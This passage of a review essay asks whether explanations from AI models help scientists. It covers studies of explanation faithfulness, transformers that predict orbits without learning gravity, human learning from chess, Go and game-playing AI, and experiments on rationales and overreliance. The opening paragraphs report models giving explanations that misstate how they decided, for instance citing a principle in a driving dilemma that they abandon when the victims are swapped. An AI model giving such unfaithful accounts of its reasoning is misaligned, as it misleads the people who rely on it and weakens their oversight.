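Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, using five other models as guessers, and found gains of 11 to 37 per cent. The explanations therefore carried information about how the models decided. But 5 to 15 per cent of them, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five guessers got the answer wrong. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places,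 it swerved. Gains were lowest on moral dilemmas like this one, at 6 per cent, and highest on diagnosing diabetes, at 43 per cent.

To test whether models have special insight into themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. This is evidence against Sarkar's strongest claim, because the models' own explanations contained something the replacements lacked. But most of the benefit came from reasons that an outsider could have supplied after seeing the answer. The tasks were also yes-or-no decisions about short descriptions, which are much simpler than a research hypothesis.

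More detailed reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because readers may not be able to tell which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had small language models solve mathematics problems, then restarted them 50 times from each point in their reasoning to see how often they reached the same answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and its chance of reaching that answer didn't change. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the chance rose from about 52 to about 94 per cent. Both sentences read like routine self-checking. Language models that tried to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline, but much worse than was possible using the restart measurements.

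*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model asked the same question twice can give different answers and different explanations, so researchers shouldn't judge faithfulness from a single run.

### Human scientists can't report their thinking reliably either

These findings are less damaging because human experts can't reliably say how they reached their own conclusions either. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, cites studies in which experts' attention often differed from the reasoning they reported. People trust experts anyway, because experts have proved reliable. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, go further and argue that a scientific explanation shouldn't claim to be a faithful report of anyone's thinking. Its purpose is to let other researchers evaluate a claim, find where they disagree and build on the work.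 On this view, the chemist needn't care whether the prediction depended on the bulky ring, because they can make the compound without the ring and see whether it dissolves.

This reply is good when someone is going to test the explanation. Sarkar partly agrees, and thinks exoplanations can be useful if they prompt people to question an output and look for arguments against it. The reply is weaker when the chemist has to decide whether the test is worth doing, because the main reason to take the model seriously may then be its record of accurate predictions. If the stated reasons didn't produce those predictions, the record isn't evidence that the reasons are true.

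Singer and Garzino Demo propose having several different models debate a claim and giving scientists the transcript. They don't think it is enough for one model to criticise itself, because a model that learned too little about a chemical interaction will generally miss the same problem when it criticises its own answer. They draw on formal results and on research into diverse groups of people, so it remains to be shown that such debates would give scientists better reasons.

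Even a faithful explanation does not show that the answer is right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relation between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers across the models and datasets it examined. The models did tend to be less certain of answers whose reasoning was unfaithful.

### A model that predicted orbits without the law of gravity

A model can make excellent predictions without having learned why they come true. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) showed this with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that from assuming the planet would not move.

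Newton's law of gravitation states that the force between two bodies depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer had learned anything like this. They trained it further on examples of the force, had it predict the force in new cases, and ran a program that searches for a short formula to fit the predictions. They did this for five samples of simulated solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out the distance and the other mass. The errors did not come from the search, which recovered Newton's law all five times when it was run on the predictions of a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities.

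An experiment with the board game Othello suggests how a convincing explanation can be wrong. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the moves of many games and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had mistakes but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the real boards. The networks had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, which was all their original training rewarded.

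A smaller experiment tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each received a planet's positions at 450 points in time and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the rest without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so a model's correct explanation of a law does not guarantee that its predictions follow that law.

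Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the transformer's design was to blame. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added random noise during training to make the network robust to its own errors. This version learned to fit ellipses, the shape Kepler had found for planetary orbits before Newton explained it. When they also limited the network to the two most recent positions, which is all Newton's laws require, they could read the gravitational force almost perfectly from its internal activity.

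This shows that a transformer can represent the force, but it is less reassuring for someone studying an unknown phenomenon. The version that fitted ellipses used up to 100 past positions and predicted orbits better than the version that represented the force. A researcher who chose by accuracy would have picked the one that did not represent the force. Liu and colleagues also knew to look for a force, and they acknowledge that their method works only if researchers know in advance what to look for. Vafa and colleagues further object that a quantity can be readable from a network that does not use it.

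### Should explanations have to pass a test?

If accuracy can't show that a model has found a cause, neither can an explanation of the model without some further check. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* (Boge and Mosig, 2024) discusses a network that identified pneumonia in X-ray images. The network had learned to recognise traces of an emergency room's X-ray machine, and more of the patients there had pneumonia. A heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output, might expose such a shortcut. But a heatmap doesn't show how the coloured area relates to disease, so an expert has to interpret it and may misinterpret it.

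Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, therefore argue that scientists should make these explanations testable, as they would any other scientific explanation. Like Freiesleben and colleagues, they distinguish explaining a network from explaining the world. Particle physicists suspected that a network was using certain physical quantities, so they statistically removed the information about those quantities from the data, and the network's performance collapsed. This showed what the network had picked up from the data, but not how it works.

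A chemist can often test a counterfactual directly by making the edited molecule, but doctors usually can't run an equivalent test because nobody can alter one feature of a patient's tissue and leave the rest alone.

Oh defends explanations that analysts produce after a model is trained. Critics object that these explanations only approximate what the network computes. Oh replies that a scientist can compare three things: the natural phenomenon, the function the network learned, and the simpler approximation offered as an explanation. The scientist can learn something about the phenomenon from the approximation even if it misses details of the network. Physicists routinely learn from deliberately simplified models, and Oh thinks explanations can likewise be true within limits that scientists state. In a network for medical diagnosis, for example, feature attributions might suggest a biological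 mechanism, which researchers could check against other evidence.

Oh's defence excludes methods that do no better than picking features at random, and Oh cites work by Bilodeau and colleagues showing that many popular methods fall into that group. The defence also excludes generative models, so it does not cover the rationales that language models write. For the remaining methods, Oh requires empirical checks, which is close to what Boge and Mosig ask for.

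They disagree about where the justification comes from. Oh thinks a reliable method can justify its explanations, just as an expert's record justifies trust in the expert. But researchers can learn that a method is reliable only by testing many of its earlier explanations, and that record, like a model's own record, is a poor guide to how well the method will work on new kinds of problem. Boge and Mosig therefore have the stronger argument when scientists are looking for something new.

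### Feeling that one understands

Even a true explanation can leave a scientist overconfident. In experiments, people have become more confident after reading explanations, but confidence in an answer is only part of the concern. Messeri, an anthropologist, and Crockett, a psychologist, distinguish three kinds of illusions of understanding that AI can create.

The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands a phenomenon more deeply than one does. A scientist might build a model that predicts something with 97 per cent accuracy and think they understand why it happens. The orbit experiment shows how wrong that could be. The illusion of exploratory breadth is the belief that one is considering every testable hypothesis when one is considering only those that AI tools can test. A sociologist with a tool that analyses numbers might stop asking questions that depend on long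 interviews, without noticing that their range of questions has shrunk. The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI tool has no point of view or can represent every point of view. For example, some researchers have proposed using language models in place of human participants, although the models reflect the views of the people who built them and wrote their training data.

Messeri and Crockett connect the last two illusions with what they call scientific monocultures. A farmer who plants a single crop gains efficiency, but one disease can destroy the whole field. Similarly, a science in which everyone uses the same methods or takes the same point of view could produce more papers while becoming more vulnerable to a shared error. The social sciences offer some precedent for methods narrowing in this way. When online studies became popular, researchers relied more on asking people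 about themselves and less on observing what they did, because questionnaires are easy to put online.

The evidence for this is indirect. Messeri and Crockett reviewed papers in which scientists described their hopes for AI, and combined this with earlier psychology research. In one experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, although they had learned nothing about how it works. Other studies found that people overestimate their knowledge after searching the internet for explanations, as do students after answering test questions with AI help. People also prefer simple, quantitative explanations, and the feeling of understanding these produce doesn't always match their actual understanding.

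These studies make the illusions plausible, but Messeri and Crockett did not run an experiment on scientists, and they leave open how expertise affects the risk. Specialists may be better than students at noticing gaps in an argument. The evidence also doesn't show whether attaching explanations to AI predictions would increase the risk. A fluent explanation could strengthen the illusion of depth, but it could also weaken it by helping the scientist make a specific prediction that might turn out wrong. For example, the explanation about the bulky ring, unlike a prediction alone, lets a chemist write down what a smaller ring should do and then check the result.

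Singer and Garzino Demo accept that monocultures are a danger but deny that AI has to cause them. They point out that nearly every major economic model failed to predict the 2008 financial crisis because economists shared the same assumptions. They propose using AI models with different designs, training data and goals, and rewarding the models that depart from the rest. The simulations by Fazelpour and colleagues give this proposal some support, since personalised advice did better than giving every researcher the same advice. But scientists would have to choose variety over convenience, and Messeri and Crockett worry that people inside a monoculture don't notice they are in one.

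### Prediction first, explanation later

In *Against Explanations* (Every, 2023), Dan Shipper suggests that scientists might do better to stop asking for explanations in fields such as psychology, where good ones have been hard to find. Freudians attribute anxiety to conflict between the conscious and unconscious mind, cognitive behaviourists to distorted thoughts, and others to trauma held in the body. Shipper argues that people have valued explanations because they seemed necessary for reliable prediction. Human intuition can predict too, but nobody can inspect it, correct it or pass it on to someone else. He argues that AI models work like intuition but are easier to inspect, correct and share, so science could use their predictions now and find the explanations later.

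Carter, in *The Legibility Problem*, expects AI systems to make discoveries in terms that people can't follow, and thinks these may be lost because "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". A discovery is useful only once someone turns it into a treatment, a material or a policy, and that work passes through laboratories, clinics and regulators.

This is too strong as a general rule. Carter's own example is metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people take although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Boge and Mosig give another example, lithium, which doctors prescribe for bipolar disorder based on randomised trials. Carter replies that metformin came out of a long series of human experiments, from herbal medicine to clinical trials, and that discoveries by AI may have no such history. But regulators could ask for trials of an AI's drug too. For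 that, they need to know what the drug is and how to test it, but not why it works.

The history of scurvy shows the risk of relying on prediction without explanation. In the eighteenth century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed in a controlled trial that lemons cured the disease. The British navy later gave its sailors a daily ration, which worked at first. Then the remedy began to fail, and for more than a century nobody could say why. Boge and Mosig attribute the failures to boiling the juice to preserve it, storing it in copper and replacing Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. The discovery of vitamin C explained the failures and led to a cheap synthetic version. Under Shipper's approach, the navy would have been right to hand out the lemons. But until it had an explanation, it couldn't tell which changes would ruin the remedy.

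The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* notes that Ptolemy's Earth-centred system predicted the positions of planets well for a thousand years. Newton's theory was barely more accurate, but the same law also accounted for falling apples and the tides. The essay concedes that the public pays for science mainly for its practical benefits and might be content with predictions alone. Yet some of those benefits depend on applying knowledge to situations that nobody has observed, which is where the orbit transformer failed.

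Carter proposes a "translation layer" of AI systems that explain other AI systems' discoveries to people. Their explanations could also be unfaithful or false, so the layer would help most if it turned each discovery into predictions that a laboratory could check.

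## Experiments that teach people strategies found by machines

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, used an online game with 1,155 people to test whether people will cross a cognitive valley after a machine has found a better strategy on the other side. Each player makes ten moves through a network of 12 nodes, along links worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points, and sees only the links that lead out of the current node. A player who avoids losses can score at most 2,000 points, from ten links worth 200 each. The valley is three losses of 50, which players must take to reach the links worth 400. A player who accepts those losses can score up to 2,650.

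A small neural network learned the better strategy by trial and error in about five minutes and 20,000 practice games. At first it avoided losses too, but it later changed its strategy. People had only a few practice games, and these games made the first generation of players avoid losses more. One participant wrote, "Picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all."

Brinkmann and colleagues arranged the players in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were trained AI models. All the other players were people. From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. The player watched a replay of that demonstrator's moves, copied them, and then tried the same network alone. After doing this for four networks,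 the player solved four new ones, and the next generation could watch those solutions. Players knew that some demonstrators might be machines, but not which ones.

| | Human-only populations | Human-machine populations |
|---|---|---|
| People used the best strategy in at least one generation | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| People still used it in the last generation | 1 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Players who described it in writing after learning from others | 1.9% | 39.8% |

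One of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that player. In the human-machine populations, roughly 30 to 50 per cent of people in each generation after the first could describe it.

The count of nine populations is generous, because a population qualified if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points. Many of the other players never mastered the strategy. The average advantage over the human-only populations also shrank, from about 405 points in the second generation to 229 in the fifth. Still, the fifth generation had this advantage without any contact with the machines, which were four generations back.

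### What the players passed on

The players gave the next generation demonstrations but no explanations. Everyone wrote down their strategy, but Brinkmann and colleagues never showed these descriptions to the new players. The people who could state the strategy had worked it out by watching moves, copying them and seeing the results.

The only other information they had was the demonstrators' average scores, and 87 per cent of them chose the highest scorer available. If a player has averaged 1,400 points and sees that a demonstrator has averaged 2,400, the player has good reason to copy the demonstrator's early losses before understanding their purpose.

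People who could state a good strategy also couldn't necessarily use it. Seven of the 120 people in the first generation of the human-only populations wrote something like the best strategy, for instance that one has to lose some points to gain some, but they scored no better than 1,000 to 1,600.

The pilot studies offer some evidence of what a written explanation would have added. In an early version of the game, players could read the correct strategy as well as watch it, and only four out of ten managed to carry it out or describe it. Making the text more prominent in a later pilot brought no significant improvement. Most players learned the strategy only after Brinkmann and colleagues simplified the game. Players also struggled in versions where they had to take an exact number of large losses, so in the final version the best strategy was to take a loss whenever one was available. The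 pilots were tiny and differed in several ways, so they are weak evidence about explanations in general, but they suggest that a correct explanation may help little if the strategy is hard to carry out.

### Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas

The players in that game were beginners with no habits to unlearn. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) worked with four of the world's best chess players. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that became stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers wanted to find ideas in the program that grandmasters did not already have, and then teach those ideas.

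AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves. Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred and a worse one it had considered, and looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger along the preferred one. If $z_t^{+}$ is the activity at step $t$ of the preferred continuation and $z_t^{-}$ the activity at the same step of the worse one, the concept is the vector $v$ that solves

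$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \text{ for every } t.$$

Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, keeps the concept simple by setting most of the entries to zero. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by preventing something. A candidate concept also had to pass two tests before it was accepted. Another network had to get better at the relevant positions after training on examples of the concept, and the concept had to be easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones.

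Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. After that, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
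| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The study had no control group, such as grandmasters who studied ordinary puzzles between the two tests, so the gain may have come partly from something more general than the concepts. Schut and colleagues mention that the first puzzles may have primed the players to look for strange moves, although players at this level do that anyway. They call the study a proof of concept.

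In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero's line first sent the bishop two squares further to provoke a pawn move, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens the defence of Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen later for a knight and a bishop. White then has the better position, despite giving up 9 points for 6 by the usual count. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards.

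Players did fall back on old habits. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that in the final test players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. One concept involved accepting a material disadvantage in return for space. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in the first test rejected it in the final test because the opponent could try to keep the extra material.

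The grandmasters saw a calculated continuation along with each recommended move, which shows what the move is for. But nobody told them what each concept was or which puzzles shared one. Schut and colleagues left out verbal descriptions because the methods for generating them can fail, and they admit that it isn't obvious what the examples of a concept have in common. If the grandmasters learned these concepts, they learned something that neither the program nor the researchers could put into words. A scientist could find such knowledge useful but would have trouble defending it to a reviewer.

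### Go professionals before and after AlphaGo

Evidence from many more experts comes from Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and over the next two years other programs of superhuman strength became available. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They had a strong program, KataGo, choose its own move in every position and estimate the chance of winning after each choice. The quality of a human move is

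$$100 - (w_{\text{AI}} - w_{\text{human}}),$$

where the two values of $w$ are the chances of winning, in per cent, after the program's move and the human's. If these are 55 and 52, the human move scores 97.

The average quality of players' moves hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Before superhuman programs appeared, the move that first made a game unlike any earlier one was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, and afterwards it was 0.09 points worse.

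The quality of professionals' moves also rose among the 60 per cent that differed from KataGo's choice, and after the twentieth move, by which point 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before. Players therefore seem to have learned something they could apply to new positions, rather than just memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the programs caused the novelty, and whether the novelty caused the improvement. A separate team, Choi, Kang and colleagues, studied the same change in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2023). They analysed nearly 750,000 moves and also found better decisions, according to Treacy's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* (2025).

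The history of Go also offers a rough comparison of demonstration with explanation. After AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, professionals could see its moves but had to guess at the reasons. Leela Zero, a free program released in October 2017, showed candidate moves, the chance of winning after each, and the predicted continuation of the game. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, examined 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. The gap between their moves and Leela Zero's barely narrowed after AlphaGo's victory. It narrowed clearly after Leela Zero's release, but only in each player's first 50 moves of a game.

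As a check, they looked at players doing military service. South Korean men have to serve for 18 to 24 months, and players in the army had little access to the new programs. Their moves did not improve to a comparable degree.

Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that experts learned from the AI's reasoning and hardly at all from its actions alone. The timing is consistent with this, but Leela Zero gave professionals many more demonstrations as well as explanations. AlphaGo's published games were limited in number, whereas a player could get a recommended move from Leela Zero for any position. Professionals had also had another 19 months to absorb AlphaGo's style. The soldiers' results don't settle whether the explanations caused the improvement, because the soldiers lacked the whole program, including its recommended moves. They also played at most about once a month, so they had less practice and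 an improvement would have been harder to detect. A cleaner test would give some players Leela Zero's recommended moves for any position but hide the winning chances and continuations.

### Written instructions for a machine's strategy

Falk Lieder's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems has put strategies found by machines into words. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2020) uses a game in which a monkey climbs a tree in three steps, and every place on the way holds a hidden gain or loss. The player can pay $1 to uncover a place before choosing a path, and the difficulty is deciding which places to uncover and when to stop. In one version, the gain or loss is at most 4 on the first step, 8 on the second and 48 on the third.

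A program first computes the best strategy. A second program, AI-Interpret, uses examples of that strategy in use to search for a short logical rule that reproduces most of its choices, setting aside those that no simple rule fits. The researchers then translate the rule into a flowchart of plain questions. In the version with large values at the top, players who follow the flowchart uncover places on the third level until they find a 48, then stop uncovering and climb.

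Anyone can run the rule as a strategy, so the loss from simplifying can be measured in points. The rule averages 39.17 points a game, against 39.97 for the strategy it summarises. In a version of the game with equally large values at every level, the rule averages 7.03 and the full strategy 9.33, so making the strategy readable loses about a quarter of the points. Scientists who read a simple account of a complicated model usually have no measure of how much the simplification loses.

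In three large experiments, people with the flowcharts planned and chose better than people without them. In a fourth, the flowcharts helped more than the usual training, in which people practise and receive feedback on their mistakes. But the flowcharts were tedious to follow, because players could only use them to check whether a step they were already considering was a good one. Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, therefore had a program write step-by-step instructions. People found these easier to understand and made better choices with them in two more realistic tasks, planning a road trip and picking a mortgage.

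Here players received the machine's strategy in words. But they could consult the text while they decided, so the results show how well people follow instructions, not what they would remember later. The text also gives instructions without the reasons for them. Looking at the top of the tree first makes sense because the two lower steps together can change the total by at most 12. If the large values were at the bottom instead, someone who knew this reason would look there first, while someone who had only the instruction would keep looking at the top. Scientists more often face a problem that differs from the one the model solved, so they need the reason.

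### When nobody keeps score

These studies show that people can adopt strategies they would almost never have found themselves, and the chess and Go results suggest that this includes experts with decades-old habits. This is encouraging for science because it means that people can learn an idea without much difficulty even if it is hard to think of. However, none of the studies randomly assigned people to see a machine's strategy with or without an explanation of why it works.

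The visible score is the part of these experiments that applies least to science. Players in the network game could see that the demonstrator's strategy worked, and could confirm it themselves within minutes. If the researcher deciding whether to leave approach B for approach G could likewise see G's true value in advance, no explanation would be necessary. But scientists may wait years to learn whether an approach was worth taking, so they have to rely partly on an explanation to judge it, where players could rely on the score. Brinkmann and colleagues also ran simulations in which learners saw less reliable scores, and strategies that were hard to discover became less likely to survive after the machines had gone.

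Chess and Go also have programs that play better than any human, so it is reasonable to score people's moves with them. The grandmasters' answers counted as right when they matched AlphaZero's choice, and programs graded the Go professionals' moves. In a field where the model is often wrong, a study that measured improvement by agreement with the model would count overreliance as improvement.

Accepting losses was also nearly always a good strategy in the network game. Brinkmann and colleagues had removed the networks in which avoiding losses scored better, about 9 per cent of those they generated, because such networks had confused players in a pilot. In research, most approaches that look bad at first stay bad, so a scientist who learned only to tolerate early failure would waste a lot of work.

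Some parts of science are more like games than others because people can get fast, reliable answers. A mathematician can check a proof without waiting for an experiment, and chemists with automated equipment can try many recipes quickly. But people don't necessarily learn from these answers. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that AlphaFold predicts protein structures far better than people can, but its predictions have not yet given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold.

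## Experiments comparing recommendations with and without explanations

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues report a field experiment that compared AI advice with and without reasons, which the game studies did not do. They worked with MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions for projects with a social purpose, and had 228 people screen 48 real entries to its 2024 challenge on global health equity. Screeners worked under one of three conditions, assigned at random: without AI, with only a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, or with that recommendation and a rationale.

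The screeners used a standard list of criteria to decide whether each entry was good enough for a fuller evaluation. Some criteria were objective and could be settled with facts, while others called for personal judgement. Lane and colleagues regard GPT-4's rationales as plausible arguments for its verdicts that may not reflect how it reached them.

In the 2026 version of the paper, GPT-4's recommendations improved the screeners' decisions only when given without rationales. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the finding that rationales led screeners to comply more without deciding better. The difference came mainly from entries that GPT-4 recommended rejecting. Screeners who read a rationale were especially likely to follow these recommendations, including the mistaken ones.

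Nobody knows which projects would have succeeded, so the experiment compared the screeners' decisions with the judgement of four human experts, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. Rejecting an entry that the panel would have advanced counted as a false negative, and advancing one that it would have rejected counted as a false positive. The experiment therefore measures how closely the screeners agreed with the panel. If the panel undervalued an unusual project, a screener who also turned it down counted as correct.

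Screeners who did not see GPT-4's recommendations made the same choice as the model in 54 per cent of cases. Among those who saw them, with or without rationales, the figure was about 75 per cent. Rationales therefore changed which recommendations people followed more than how many they followed. They reduced false positives and substantially increased false negatives.

This matters even if the total number of errors hardly changes. Suppose, as an invented example, that the panel would advance 40 of 100 entries. Screeners with bare recommendations wrongly advance 18 entries and wrongly reject 10, for a total of 28 errors. With rationales, they wrongly advance 12 and wrongly reject 18, for a total of 30, and only 22 of the 40 good entries survive instead of 30. Later evaluators can still catch a weak entry that got through, but they never see a good one that the screeners rejected.

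The 2026 paper attributes the extra rejections to screeners checking less: "narratives suppress productive overrides by substituting persuasive text for independent verification". An override is productive when the screener is right to reject the model's advice. Screeners who see only the word "fail" have to look at the entry to find out what might be wrong with it, but a fluent list of faults gives them a justification without that check. Rejection is also easy to justify when little is known, because it commits nobody to spending money, and people tend to give more weight to negative information than to positive.

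The rationales in this experiment seem to have made people more cautious, when the hope was that explanations would give scientists a reason to take a risk. This is a bad sign for ideas on the far side of a cognitive valley, because their early steps look poor and a model can easily list what is wrong with them.

### Earlier readings of the same experiment

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier version of the paper, mainly reports whether screeners followed the advice. Screeners who received GPT-4's advice, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than screeners without AI. When GPT-4 objected on objective grounds, adding a rationale made no significant difference to whether screeners followed it, but when it objected on subjective grounds, they followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave a rationale. The results were similar for experts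 and non-experts.

In that version, screeners who clicked more on GPT-4's objective reasons for failing an entry also overruled those reasons more often, especially when they were shown a rationale. Lane and colleagues took this as a sign of closer scrutiny. But the screeners chose how much to click, and those who already disagreed with the model may have clicked more.

By August 2025 the paper had a new title, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025). It concluded from 3,002 decisions that rationales increased reliance on the AI and did not strengthen human judgement. In the conference version, Lane and colleagues still found that people screened better with AI recommendations than without them, but that adding rationales brought no further improvement. They also reported some evidence that rationales led people to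 reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential.

All of these versions describe 228 screeners and 48 entries, so the change must come from the analysis. It's fairly safe to conclude that the rationales didn't improve decisions. Whether they also cancelled the benefit of the advice depends on which version is right.

The screeners were also not scientists judging work in their own field. Lane and colleagues counted 72 as experts because they were employees, sponsors or reviewers of MIT Solve, and the other 156 were volunteers from its community. They were screening quickly, and a scientist about to spend two years on an idea has more reason to check the model's argument.

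### Predictions about strangers

Marusich and colleagues used cases with known answers, so their experiment didn't need a panel. They gave 320 online participants short tables of facts about people. Half of the participants judged whether students had passed a course, and the other half judged whether adults in US census data earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right in roughly two-thirds of the student cases and three-quarters of the income cases. One group saw only the tables and the predictions. Three other groups also read GPT-4o's rationales, written in a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive style.

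Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right. Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive rationales would lower accuracy, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). The rationales did not noticeably affect calibration either. People followed the predictions more often when they saw neutral rationales than when they saw the predictions alone. Extremely persuasive rationales had less effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off.

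In an exploratory analysis, people who saw only the AI's predictions followed right ones more often than wrong ones, so they could partly tell them apart. Adding rationales increased how often people followed wrong predictions at least as much as how often they followed right ones, which may be why accuracy did not rise. Of the 80 people in each condition, 24 were more accurate than the AI with predictions alone, 25 with neutral rationales, and 18 and 19 with the two persuasive styles. These differences may be due to chance.

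One student in the data was 17, studied five to ten hours a week and had never failed a class. A rationale might cite these facts as reasons to expect a pass, but it could only repeat what participants already had in the table. They could confirm every fact and still not know whether this student was an exception, and the model's errors were often among the exceptions.

Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* were no better at catching errors with explanations either. They corrected wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their appropriate reliance improved slightly with explanations because they accepted more of the correct advice.

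### An energy forecast judged by language models

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. All 2,730 judgements came from two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which stood in for readers without technical training. The results therefore can't show how people respond to the rationales for the forecasts, but the experiments do test whether the rationales contain anything that a capable reader of text can use.

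The same two language models wrote the rationales. They received each forecast and its feature attributions, such as how much the previous week's consumption had raised or lowered the forecast, and turned them into at most six bullet points. Earlier research had found that automated graders rated such texts highly for plausibility and clarity.

In the first experiment, the judges had to say whether each forecast was off by less than 5 per cent, 5 to 15 per cent, 15 to 30 per cent, or more. They chose the right range 41.7 per cent of the time when they had the forecast, the attributions and the forecasting model's average error, and 39.2 per cent when they also had the rationale. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. The task was so hard that the judges would have done better by always choosing 5 to 15 per cent, which was right for 29 of the 60 forecasts, or 48 per cent.

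Average confidence rose from 3.33 out of 5 with the least information to 3.92 with the most. But most of the increase came from the numbers, and the rationale added only 0.11, which was not significant. The second experiment, which compared rationales with uninformative text, provides better evidence that rationales inflate confidence. The judges became more confident when they had text to read, whatever it contained.

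Rationales did the most harm when the forecasting model received inputs unlike those it had learned from. The judges were supposed to notice that its predictions were unreliable, but they did so less often when they had a rationale. A language model asked to explain a strange forecast will usually find some reason for it, which can make the forecast look normal. Scientists working at the edge of what is known face the same danger, though only an experiment with people could show whether they respond in the same way.

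### Puzzles and arguments

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested university students from scientific and technical fields on two kinds of problem, and rationales helped with one of them. The first was a visual puzzle in which students picked the missing panel of a pattern of shapes from eight options.

In a small study, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, and could change their own answer each time. After they saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0 per cent to 49.8 per cent, but their confidence barely changed (from 3.66 to 3.61 on a scale of 1 to 5). After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose to 3.81, but their accuracy did not improve (48.8 per cent).

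In a larger study, Cohen and colleagues put 100 students into five groups of 20. One group worked without AI. The other four each saw the AI's answers in a different form: the answer by itself, with a written rationale, with a heatmap, or with the probability the AI gave to each of the puzzle's eight options. Cohen and colleagues chose ten puzzles for each group so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Students without AI solved 24.6 per cent of the puzzles, while the four groups with AI solved between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent. The differences among those four were not significant.

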